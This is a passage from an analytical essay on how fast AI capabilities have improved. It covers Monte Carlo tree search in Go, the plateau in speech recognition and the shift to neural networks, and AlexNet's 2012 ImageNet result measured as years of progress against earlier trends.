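3. Random playout: it plays from there to the end of the game with random moves and scores the result.
4. Back-up: it updates the counts for every position in the tree that it passed through.

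In the example above, the opponent's correct reply soon shows a high win rate for the opponent, so the selection step chooses it in most playouts. The original move's win rate then drops to reflect the move's actual strength. The tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

The selection step has to balance two aims. A program that always picks the move with the best record may abandon a good move after a few unlucky playouts, while one that spreads its playouts evenly wastes most of them. Gamblers choosing between slot machines with unknown odds face the same problem, and Kocsis and Szepesvári borrowed a known solution to it. UCT, short for upper confidence bounds on trees, gives each move a the score

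score(a) = W(a)/N(a) + c √(ln N / N(a))

N(a) is the number of playouts that began with move a, W(a) is the number of those that the player to move won, and N is the total number of playouts from the position. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often. The constant c sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose a program has run 100 playouts on three candidate moves, 60 of them on the corner move, and c = 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so the bonus for the corner move is √(4.605/60), or about 0.28.

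| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Side | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Centre | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries the centre next, although that move has the lowest win rate, because ten playouts are too few to judge it reliably. If the next four playouts through the centre all lose, its win rate falls to 4/14 and its score to 0.86, and the program tries the side move. With c = 0.2, it would have chosen the corner instead of the centre. Given a large enough c and enough playouts, UCT is certain to find the best move, though Gelly and colleagues warn that this may take a very long time.

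### Crazy Stone and MoGo

The method succeeded first on the small 9×9 board, which has fewer moves to try and shorter games. Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the Computer Olympiad in 2006. MoGo, from a team in France, beat the professional Guo Juan in a fast 9×9 game in 2007 and the professional Catalin Taranu in a slower one in 2008. In 2009 the program Fuego won an even 9×9 game against Zhou Junxun, a 9 dan, the top professional grade.

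MoGo's programmers had improved the basic method in several ways. In the playouts, MoGo chose at random among moves that fitted patterns devised by experts, instead of among all legal moves. Because a good move in Go often stays good whatever happens elsewhere on the board, MoGo also used Brügmann's idea of judging a move by every playout in which the player made it at any point, not just those that began with it. This gives a quick but sometimes misleading estimate, so MoGo relied on it less as more playouts began with the move. According to *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011), two such extensions to the search made MoGo the first program to reach dan level on the 9×9 board.

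Developers had to tune these programs by experiment, because sensible changes could weaken them. Using stronger but more predictable moves in playouts sometimes made a program play worse, because it then repeated the same mistakes in every playout. MoGo also played best with c = 0, without the exploration bonus that distinguishes UCT. Gelly and colleagues suggest that a single playout already gave MoGo information about many moves, so it had little need to try unpromising ones deliberately.

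Progress on the full board took longer. In 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-core supercomputer and given a nine-stone handicap, beat the 8-dan professional Kim Myungwan. Crazy Stone beat the 4-dan professional Aoba Kaori that year with eight stones and then with seven. The Japanese program Zen beat Aoba with six in 2010.

### What faster computers now bought

Monte Carlo tree search can always use more playouts, and many processors can run them at once. The doubling experiments that Grace collected used such programs, including MoGo and the weaker FatMan. In the middle of the range, doubling the number of playouts added roughly 100 Elo points. FatMan needed 1,024 playouts a move to match MoGo with 64. That is four doublings, so MoGo's better software was worth about 400 points.

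Spreading the search over many machines helped less than these figures suggest. A program that runs its playouts one after another can use each result to choose where to search next, but one that runs hundreds at once has to start them before the earlier results arrive.

Thompson and colleagues ran the same regression for Go as for chess, using 104 observations from 1990 onwards. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as the 242 in chess. But computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation in Go ratings, against 88 per cent in chess, and the typical error was 396 points, compared with 180 in chess.

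The fit is probably looser for several reasons. The regression fits one line to older programs that could hardly benefit from extra speed, Monte Carlo programs that could, and the neural networks that came later. It also uses different hardware measures for the two games. For chess it uses the number of positions a program examined per second, which partly reflects the programmers' skill, but for Go it uses arithmetic operations per second. The Go ratings are also indirect. Thompson and colleagues inferred a program's grade from its opponent's grade and the handicap, then converted that to Elo with a European Go Federation scale.

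The 2008 games show that hardware and results could be only loosely connected. Crazy Stone won its eight-stone game on a personal computer with eight processor cores, while MoGo used a hundred times as many. On Wedd's scale, that win and MoGo's nine-stone win both suggest a strength of about 1 kyu, although the regression associates a hundredfold difference in computing power with a gap of 492 points. Each estimate rests on a single game, and Kim thought MoGo was stronger, at 2 or 3 dan.

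The contrast with chess is smaller when the errors are converted into years of progress. Go programs gained 84 Elo points a year on average, so an error of 396 points equals 4.7 years of progress. In chess, an error of 180 points equals 4.8 years. But the Go regression covers only about half as many years as the chess one, so a similar error in years is a larger share of the Go trend.

### Zen's rise

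Zen, which played on KGS as Zen19, was ranked 1 dan there in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). The post first credited this rise to Monte Carlo search with almost no built-in Go knowledge, but readers pointed out that Zen's playouts contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge. Other readers estimated that its 5 dan rank on KGS was equivalent to only about 3 dan in Europe.

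KGS ranks are still useful for measuring the change, because the older programs had them too. The programs rose six grades in about three years, from 6 kyu just before Monte Carlo tree search to 1 dan in 2009. Grace estimates that they had gained roughly one grade a year over the previous three decades, so they made six years of progress in three. Under AI Impacts' method, that would be a discontinuity of three years. By 2012 they had risen ten grades in six years, which put them four years ahead of the old rate. The jump would be far larger if measured against the nearly flat years before 2006.

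John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, bet $1,000 in 1997 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. He lost a rematch to Zen 3–1 in January 2012. His forecast was much better than that of the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go.

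### A forecast from 2011, and a slowdown

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the recent trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage reports this forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) and counts it as one year off. The post dates from February 2016, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui and shortly before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Extrapolating from Zen's ranks alone gives a similar date. Zen had gained three grades in two years and stood at 4 dan, five grades below the top professionals on Wedd's scale. At that rate it would have caught up in a little over three years.

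Other informed people expected a longer wait. A player in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) called the progress "stunning" and guessed ten years. Deep Blue's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had also suggested about ten years in 2007. He was then organising a student project in Beijing, and *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (Shriver, 2007) quotes his hope that it would lead to "a full-scale project to dethrone the best human players". Hsu's date was nearly right, but he favoured alpha-beta search and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part, whereas AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search.

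Yamashita's date also proved more accurate than the trend he based it on. In March 2012 Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in fast games. Of 27 people who answered a poll in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), 22 expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years. The programs' highest ranks on the server rose more slowly than that. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a match without handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan. It won the first game but lost the match. At Zen's earlier pace, the best programs would have reached 8 dan by then.

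The handicap results are more favourable. Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with four stones in March 2012 and another top professional with three in June 2013, which is close to the old rate of a stone a year. But these were single exhibition games, and the British Go Association doubts how seriously the professionals took them. Games on CGOS, a server where programs play each other automatically, would be a better check. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes progress there as slow from 2006 to 2012, but the server was closed from 2012 to 2015, when the slowdown would have shown.

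## Speech recognition: a plateau in the 2000s and the change to neural networks

NIST began testing speech recognisers on telephone conversations in the mid-1990s, but the last such test listed in its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* took place in autumn 2004. This leaves a gap in the record until 2011, when neural networks produced their first large improvement on this kind of speech. Around that time, several well-informed people concluded that recognisers had almost stopped improving, and one thought error rates were approaching a floor.

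### How the older recognisers worked

Until about 2010, the leading recognisers combined two estimates. An acoustic model estimated how likely a speaker was to produce the recorded sounds when saying a particular sequence of words. A language model estimated how likely anyone was to say those words at all. With X for the recording and W for a candidate sequence of words, the recogniser looked for the W with the highest value of

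P(X | W) × P(W)

By Bayes' rule, this is also the most probable sequence given the recording. The language model matters because different phrases can sound alike. "Recognise speech" is hard to tell from "wreck a nice beach" when spoken quickly. Suppose the recorded sounds are twice as likely if the speaker said "wreck a nice beach", but "recognise speech" is fifty times as common. The product then favours "recognise speech" by 25 to 1.

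Most language models estimated the probability of each word from the two or three words before it by counting word sequences in a large collection of text.

The acoustic model was more complicated. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, explain that every 10 milliseconds the software converts a window of about 25 milliseconds of sound into a list of numbers. A hidden Markov model then treats each word as a chain of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each speech sound. At each step the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, so the same chain can fit slow and fast speech. The states are "hidden" because the software has only the sound and must infer which state produced it.

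For each state, the model also needs an estimate of which sounds are likely. This estimate came from a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves that together can cover the many ways people pronounce the same sound. One acoustic model that IBM built for NIST's 2004 test contained 849,000 of these curves (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006, *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*).

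At first, the neural network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. It took several neighbouring windows of sound as input and gave a probability for every state. The Markov model used the probability of the sound given the state, so the software divided the network's output for each state by how common that state was. Developers could keep the rest of the recogniser, including decades of work on language models and searching through candidate sentences. They could also measure the network's contribution by swapping it in and changing nothing else.

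### A curve that restarted with every new test

As recognisers improved, the organisers of the American tests moved on to harder speech. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) lists the types of speech in order: commands with a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar, newspaper articles read aloud, broadcast news, and finally telephone conversations. The main collections used in the telephone tests were Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely.

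The table below gives the lowest error rates in some of these tests. The telephone results up to 1997 come from ISIP, a university speech research group, and the broadcast results come from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). The figure for 2000 comes from NIST (2000), and those for 2003 and 2004 come from Chen and colleagues. The meeting result comes from *The Rich Transcription 2005 Spring Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Fiscus, Radde and colleagues).

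| Date | Kind of speech | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | Switchboard | 43% |
| 1997 | Broadcast news | 16.2% |
| Autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II, a later collection | 35.1% |
| Autumn 1997 | CallHome | 53.7% |
| 1998 | Broadcast news | 13.5% |
| March 2000 | Switchboard and CallHome together | 25.4% |
| Spring 2003 | Telephone conversations | 20.4% |
| Autumn 2004 | The 2003 recordings again | 16.1% |
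| Spring 2005 | Meetings, with distant microphones | 30.0% |

Measured on whichever test was newest, the error rate fell from 43 to 30 per cent in ten years, but on telephone speech alone it fell by more than half. Much of the difference comes from where the microphone was placed. In the first meeting test, NIST found that recognisers did about as well as on telephone calls when each speaker wore a microphone, but a single distant microphone nearly doubled the error rate.

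In telephone speech recognition, most individual ideas helped only a little. At a 1996 workshop at Johns Hopkins University, three teams added knowledge about varying pronunciations, speaking styles and grammar to existing recognisers. According to ISIP, each reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. A fourth team worked with a recogniser that already used a neural network alongside a Markov model, and reduced its error rate from 64.9 to 59 per cent, still far above the 43 per cent that the best system had reached the year before.

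The gains were larger from 2002 to 2004, when the American defence research agency DARPA funded the EARS programme. IBM reduced its error rate on the 2003 recordings from 20.4 to 16.1 per cent by using better training methods and 2,100 hours of transcribed speech, about ten times as much as before. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), who built a rival system, cut their error rate by 22.8 per cent in a year, to 13.5 per cent on a separate set of recordings. Both teams used Gaussian mixtures, although Chen and colleagues already described neural-network methods as "increasingly successful" and suggested combining them with their own.

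### What people concluded from the plateau

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published *Rest in Peas*, an essay on the death of speech recognition. Fortner (2010) wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" and that funding had then ended. Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010), a summary of the essay, puts accuracy at 80 per cent for machines and about 98 per cent for people, a tenfold difference in errors. In a passage quoted by kmaclean (2010) on the speech forum VoxForge, Fortner argues that sound alone doesn't carry enough information, even with statistics from enormous numbers of example phrases, and that the approach of the previous two decades "has hit a dead end".

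A reply in *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, published in Speech Technology, compared declaring speech recognition dead to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the moon. The comparison defends the usefulness of speech recognition more than its rate of progress.

Fortner's date for the plateau was wrong for telephone speech, because the EARS systems made large gains after 2001. The plateau could only have begun at the end of 2004, when NIST stopped running the test that would have shown it. Fortner's human benchmark was also too strict for telephone calls, in which professional transcribers later got 5 to 11 per cent of words wrong.

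Specialists were pessimistic too. According to Grace, the speech researcher Roger Moore said in January 2012 that progress in transcription was slowing and that error rates on conversational speech appeared to be approaching a floor of 20 to 50 per cent. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote the same year that most language and vision software levelled off well below human ability, after which further gains were "extremely difficult and extremely slow". According to Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a keynote speaker at Interspeech 2012, a leading speech conference, argued that the standard approach had a basic flaw.

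Moore's floor was already doubtful when he proposed it. IBM had reached an error rate of 16.1 per cent on telephone conversations in 2004, below the bottom of his range, although the upper part of the range fits meetings recorded with distant microphones. He had better grounds for expecting slow progress from more data. Moore (2003) observed in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that extra training data almost always reduced errors. But earlier experiments on broadcast news had found that each further reduction of the same size in the error rate required multiplying the data by the same factor. Grace reports that Moore's extrapolations reached zero errors at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, or 68 to 1,140 years of continuous talking. This estimate was reasonable for a recogniser whose method stayed the same and whose training data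 increased.

### The change of acoustic model, 2009 to 2012

The new networks first showed promise in about 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud, used for recognising individual speech sounds. That task needs little data and computing power, but success on it did not guarantee success on whole conversations. Researchers then combined the networks with the finely divided states used in full-scale recognisers, and this cut errors by 16 per cent in an early experiment.

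In 2011, Seide, Li and Yu replaced the Gaussian mixtures in a recogniser with a deep neural network (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*). This cut the error rate on part of NIST's 2003 telephone recordings from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, a reduction of about a third. The network had up to nine hidden layers, distinguished over 9,000 states and was trained on just over 300 hours of speech, according to a follow-up by Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription*.

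This was a large gain over an otherwise similar recogniser, but not a record. IBM's 2004 system had made fewer errors on the full set of 2003 recordings. It was trained on seven times as much speech and, unlike the Microsoft recogniser, adapted to each speaker and processed the recordings several times. A forecaster who tracked only the best published score would have missed the most important result of the decade.

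In November 2012, four research groups that had worked on the method published a joint overview, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). They reported that deep networks had beaten Gaussian mixtures on a variety of speech tests, sometimes by a large margin. Agreement among four groups made it much less likely that the gain depended on one team's data or tuning.

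Expectations changed quickly. In *Speech Recognition Is About To Get Frighteningly Good* (December 2014), Clark reported being told that speech recognition was where image recognition had been in 2011, the year before a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. A month later, and only three years after his remark about the floor, Moore called speech recognition "effectively a solved problem" in a lecture titled *Beyond Siri* (2015). He said the open challenge was to work out why people say what they say.

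### The parity claims of 2016 and 2017

By 2016 developers were also using neural networks in the language model and combining several networks in one recogniser. In October 2016 Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity on the telephone recordings from NIST's 2000 test. Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM disputed this five months later in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They had built a slightly better recogniser but had also found better human transcribers.

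| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft and IBM tested human transcribers under different conditions. Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers that the recordings were special. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. IBM's contractor chose transcribers for the quality of their past work, taught them the official conventions and had them listen to the recordings three or four times. They spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech before a senior colleague checked the result.

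Human error rates depend heavily on how carefully people transcribe. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 2003 recordings in which very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of words, and those working quickly disagreed on 9.6 per cent. They also tried to trace the 4 per cent human error rate that researchers had long quoted for Switchboard, and found only a reference to a "personal communication".

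On Switchboard, IBM's recogniser was more accurate than two of the three transcribers were before their work was checked, so a claim of parity with an ordinary professional is defensible. On CallHome, even the least accurate of the three was much more accurate than the recogniser. Saon and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two estimates of human error on CallHome to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out.

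The Switchboard test also favours machines because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Only 15 of the almost 2,000 hours of speech used to train IBM's system came from calls like those in CallHome. Saon and colleagues considered parity attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Even so, progress had been faster than some of the researchers behind it expected. In 2014 Huang, Baker and Reddy hoped that machines would match human speech recognition in everyday situations within 40 years. Two years later Xuedong Huang co-authored Microsoft's claim of parity with humans, though on a much narrower task.

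### A steeper slope, with no ten-year jump

Saon and colleagues also ran their recogniser on the 2003 recordings. Hardly anyone had used these for over a decade, so developers had had little chance to tune their systems to them. With a single neural acoustic model, the error rate was 10.2 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for IBM's 2004 Gaussian system. The two systems were trained on nearly the same amount of transcribed speech, so more data can't explain the gain. Computing power may have helped. In 2004, one pass of an advanced training procedure over 2,000 hours of speech had taken IBM more than 80 processor-days. In 2017, fourteen passes of a simpler procedure took about two weeks on one graphics card.

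Between spring 2003 and autumn 2004, the lowest error rate on these recordings fell by about 15 per cent a year. From then until March 2017 it fell by less than 4 per cent a year on average. IBM's full system, which combined several networks and used better language models, made 19 to 24 per cent fewer errors on the 2000 recordings than the single model did. A similar gain on the 2003 recordings would bring the error rate to about 8 per cent and the average improvement since 2004 to between 5 and 6 per cent a year. That average includes the rapid gains from neural networks, so there must have been a plateau of several years with very little progress, although it began later than Fortner thought.

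AI Impacts' method converts the 2011 result into years of progress. At the EARS rate of 15 per cent a year, the fall from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent equals two and a half years. A longer baseline, from 43 per cent in 1995 to 16.1 per cent in 2004, gives a rate of about 10 per cent a year, at which the same fall equals almost four years. This baseline is only a rough guide because it mixes different recordings. Even if the whole gain had carried over at once to the best systems, it would fall well short of the ten-year threshold.

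Saon and colleagues give the best error rates on Switchboard as 14 per cent "just a few years ago", then 8.0, 6.6 and 5.8 per cent, before their own 5.5 per cent. IBM's 2015 system reached 8.0 per cent, so the error rate fell by about 17 per cent a year over the next two years, close to the rate during EARS. Compared with the plateau, this was a lasting increase in the rate of progress, spread over several years. It would count as a huge jump only if the earlier rate were assumed to be close to zero, and that rate can't be measured well because there were no official telephone tests after 2004.

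If the error rate on the 2003 recordings had kept falling by 10 per cent a year, it would have dropped from 16.1 per cent in 2004 to 4.5 per cent in March 2017, about the level of very careful human transcribers. The actual rate was 8 to 10 per cent. Neural networks had restored fast progress, but on this test they had not yet made up for the plateau. This result was worse than a forecaster in 2010 would have predicted by extending the pre-2004 trend, but better than extending the plateau would have suggested.

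Progress on Switchboard later slowed again. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports that the best published error rate in June 2022 was 4.3 per cent. The rate had fallen by about 5 per cent a year since IBM's result.

### After parity: clean speech and everything else

In early 2017, Miles Brundage gave a 60 per cent chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of the year. Brundage scored this forecast as false in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), because machines still fell short of broad human-level performance, especially with background noise, unfamiliar accents or several speakers. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, gave a penalty of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. Across the year's forecasts, Brundage did best where there were numbers to extrapolate,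 and worse when relying on a few optimistic experts or a feeling that a field was "hot".

Awni Hannun made the same point about Switchboard in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017). He noted that its test consists of conversations between native English speakers, and argued that recognisers worked for some people most of the time. In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues also doubted that the very low error rates on standard tests applied to real conversations.

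By April 2026, the best systems had error rates of 1.5 to 2 per cent on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of read speech. *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*, from the test-tracking website Codesota, describes this part as effectively solved because the remaining errors are about as common as mistakes in the reference transcripts. Codesota's *Speech Recognition* reports that error rates for noisy, accented and multilingual speech are two to three times those for clean speech.

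Progress on conversations among several people is harder to track. NIST's series of meeting tests ended in 2009, so it has no recent figure to compare with the 30.0 per cent of 2005. A newer NIST series began with a pilot in 2017, according to NIST's *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations*. It uses recordings from some of the most difficult acoustic conditions, so its results belong on a separate curve.

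## Image classification: the 2012 ImageNet result and what followed

Neural networks changed image classification a year after their first large gain on telephone speech. The change was easier to see because it happened in a public contest that already had two years of results. In 2012 a neural network misclassified 16.4 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures, while the best entry from any other team misclassified 26.2 per cent.

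### Features designed by hand

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel. These numbers can change greatly when a dog in the picture turns its head or walks into the shade. Before 2012, leading programs therefore worked in two stages. First, hand-designed formulas turned the pixels into features, which were numbers meant to stay roughly the same under such changes. Then a classifier learned from labelled pictures which features went with which category.

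The Oxford team's basic 2012 entry was typical (ImageNet, 2012). The program took patches of several sizes from across the picture and recorded the edges and colours in each. It compared these patches with 1,024 bell curves that described common kinds of patch, much as speech recognisers of the time used bell curves to describe sounds. The differences gave about 135,000 numbers for edges and as many again for colours. For each category, the classifier multiplied these numbers by learned weights and added up the results. The five categories with the highest totals were its guesses. More training could not recover any detail that the formulas had discarded, such as the detail that separates two breeds of dog.

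From 2005, the main test was PASCAL VOC, a yearly European contest. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge* that the organisers labelled new pictures every year and withheld the test answers until the contest was over. This made cheating difficult but also made scores from different years hard to compare. The contest began with four categories and grew to twenty.

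In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out to collect labelled pictures of every kind of everyday object. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that a mentor told Li the idea went "way too far", and that many colleagues doubted the programs of the day could use so much data. Li and a student calculated that labelling would take more than 18 years, but workers hired through Amazon's online marketplace finished it in two. The collection, ImageNet, had 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories when Li's group presented it in 2009.

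The first ImageNet contest, in 2010, was a "taster competition" attached to PASCAL VOC, according to ImageNet (2010). It used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and more than seventy times as many pictures as VOC had that year. A team led by the electronics company NEC won with an error rate of 28.2 per cent, and Xerox came second with 33.6 per cent. Xerox won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8 per cent. Both winners used hand-designed features.

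### How AlexNet worked

Three researchers at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, later known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction, describes a network that learns its own features from raw pixels.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each is a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 weights. The software lays a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the picture, an operation called convolution. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right gives a high total wherever the picture is brighter on the left, so it detects one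 kind of vertical edge.

Using the same filter across the whole image reduces the number of weights needed. The first layer takes in 150,528 numbers and produces 290,400. It would need about 44 billion weights if each output had its own weight for each input, but 96 filters need only about 35,000. This design assumes that nearby pixels in a photograph are the most closely related and that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

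Four more convolutional layers apply filters to the output of earlier layers, so they can respond to combinations of edges and then to larger shapes. Three ordinary layers follow, and the last gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

Between layers, the network uses rectified linear units, which replace negative totals with zero and leave positive totals unchanged. Earlier networks usually limited each total to a narrow range with an S-shaped function such as tanh. That function is nearly flat for large inputs (tanh 3 is 0.995 and tanh 4 is 0.999), so changing a weight hardly changes the output, and the network learns slowly. In one test on small pictures, a network with rectified linear units reached the same training error six times faster than one with tanh units.

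AlexNet had 60 million weights but only 1.2 million training pictures, so it could easily have memorised the pictures instead of learning what those in each category had in common. To reduce this risk, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of each picture. They also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units for each training example so that no unit can rely on any particular other unit.

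The network was too large for the memory of one graphics card, so the team split it evenly between two cards sold for video games. The halves exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

Most of these parts already existed. Yann LeCun had developed convolutional networks about twenty years earlier, and by the 1990s banks were using them to read cheques. According to Understanding AI, a network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers to AlexNet's eight, but only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. Other researchers had already tried rectified units and graphics cards. Dropout was new, though the team had developed it before the contest.

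Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured how much some of their refinements reduced the top-5 error. Using a second graphics card to double the number of filters cut it by 1.2 percentage points. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring filters cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised small areas cut it by 0.3. Together, these refinements account for less than a third of the gap between AlexNet and its nearest rival. Most of the gap must come from training a large convolutional network on a large set of pictures, which rectified units, dropout and graphics cards made practical.

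### Three, four or six years

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, confirm the winning error rates of 28.2, 25.8 and 16.4 per cent for 2010 to 2012 among entries that used only the official training pictures. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* converts the drop from 2011 to 2012 into years of progress at the earlier rate, using three scales, and subtracts the year that had passed.

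| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years' worth of progress | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Number of times the error halved | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Pictures classified per error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The second scale is the logarithm of the error and the third is its reciprocal. AI Impacts rounds the results to three, four and six years. It considers the last two scales more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 50 to 49 per cent is surely easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. AlexNet falls short of the ten-year threshold on all three scales. The team's other entry, which was also trained on extra ImageNet pictures, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, which would raise the largest figure only to seven years.

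But the earlier trend consists of only two data points, which many different curves would fit. They also came from somewhat different tests, since the organisers had replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011. If the true improvement that year was 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.4, the discontinuity becomes seven, nine or twelve years, depending on the scale. It nearly disappears if the trend is based on Xerox's results alone. Xerox cut its error rate by 7.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and at that rate AlexNet was less than three months early.

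The changing categories didn't create the jump, which also appears in the Toronto team's results on the 2010 pictures. Those results are a better check because the categories are the same throughout. The error rate was 28.2 per cent for the 2010 winner, 25.7 per cent for the best later method with hand-designed features and 17.0 per cent for the new network. If each step took a year, the discontinuity is between two and a half and five years.

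The other 2012 entries also suggest that the old approach had stalled. The best of them did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, on a test with 90 new categories. Hand-designed features had gained about two points in two years. At that rate, AlexNet's lead of nearly ten points would equal almost ten years of progress. A forecaster in 2011 could not have foreseen the apparent stall, but it shows how little can be inferred from the earlier trend. AlexNet's lead was not due to chance, because the test set was large enough for Russakovsky and colleagues to put its error rate between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence.

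### What was visible beforehand

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Banks use LeCun's convolutional networks to read cheques |
| 2006 | Nvidia releases CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations |
| 2009 | Li's group presents ImageNet, and Hinton's group trains a speech network on graphics cards |
| 2011 | Convolutional networks trained on graphics cards by Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland win contests in reading handwritten Chinese characters and recognising German traffic signs |
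| 2011 | A deep network cuts errors on telephone speech by about a third |
| 2012 | The best error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, is below 0.3 per cent, close to human performance |

The 2011 contests came closest to a direct warning of the 2012 result, because the same type of network, running on the same type of hardware, competed in them against other methods. But a sceptic could reasonably have replied that characters and traffic signs fill the frame and come in standard designs, while an ImageNet picture may show a hook or a water bottle from any angle, in any surroundings. Earlier attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complicated pictures had also gone badly.

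Early results in the ImageNet contest gave no reason to favour neural networks. In 2010 a team from Harbin used one to compress its hand-designed features. According to ImageNet's results, that entry got 98.8 per cent of the pictures wrong, hardly better than random guessing.

In 2012 all of AlexNet's rivals in the classification task still used hand-designed features. Their entries are good evidence of what specialists expected, because the teams built them before the result was known. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers thought a network could never learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone, and that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' account, but Li, who ran the contest, remembers much the same. After two years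 of small gains, Li had begun to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for any program, and thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

Hinton was the obvious exception. After the 2009 speech result, he told about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. LeCun had also worked on neural networks for decades, and when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Both had long expected neural networks to win eventually, but that is a much weaker forecast than a ten-point lead in 2012.

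### Was there a new smooth trend?

The 2012 paper predicted that its results should improve simply with faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. The table below gives the winning error rates in later years, mostly from the organisers' slides (Park, Liu and colleagues, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, 2017). The last column shows how many years ahead of trend each winner was, if the error rate had kept falling by the same percentage each year as it did between 2010 and 2011.

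| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from previous year | Entries | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 35 | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 15 | – |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 29 | 4 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 81 | 7 |
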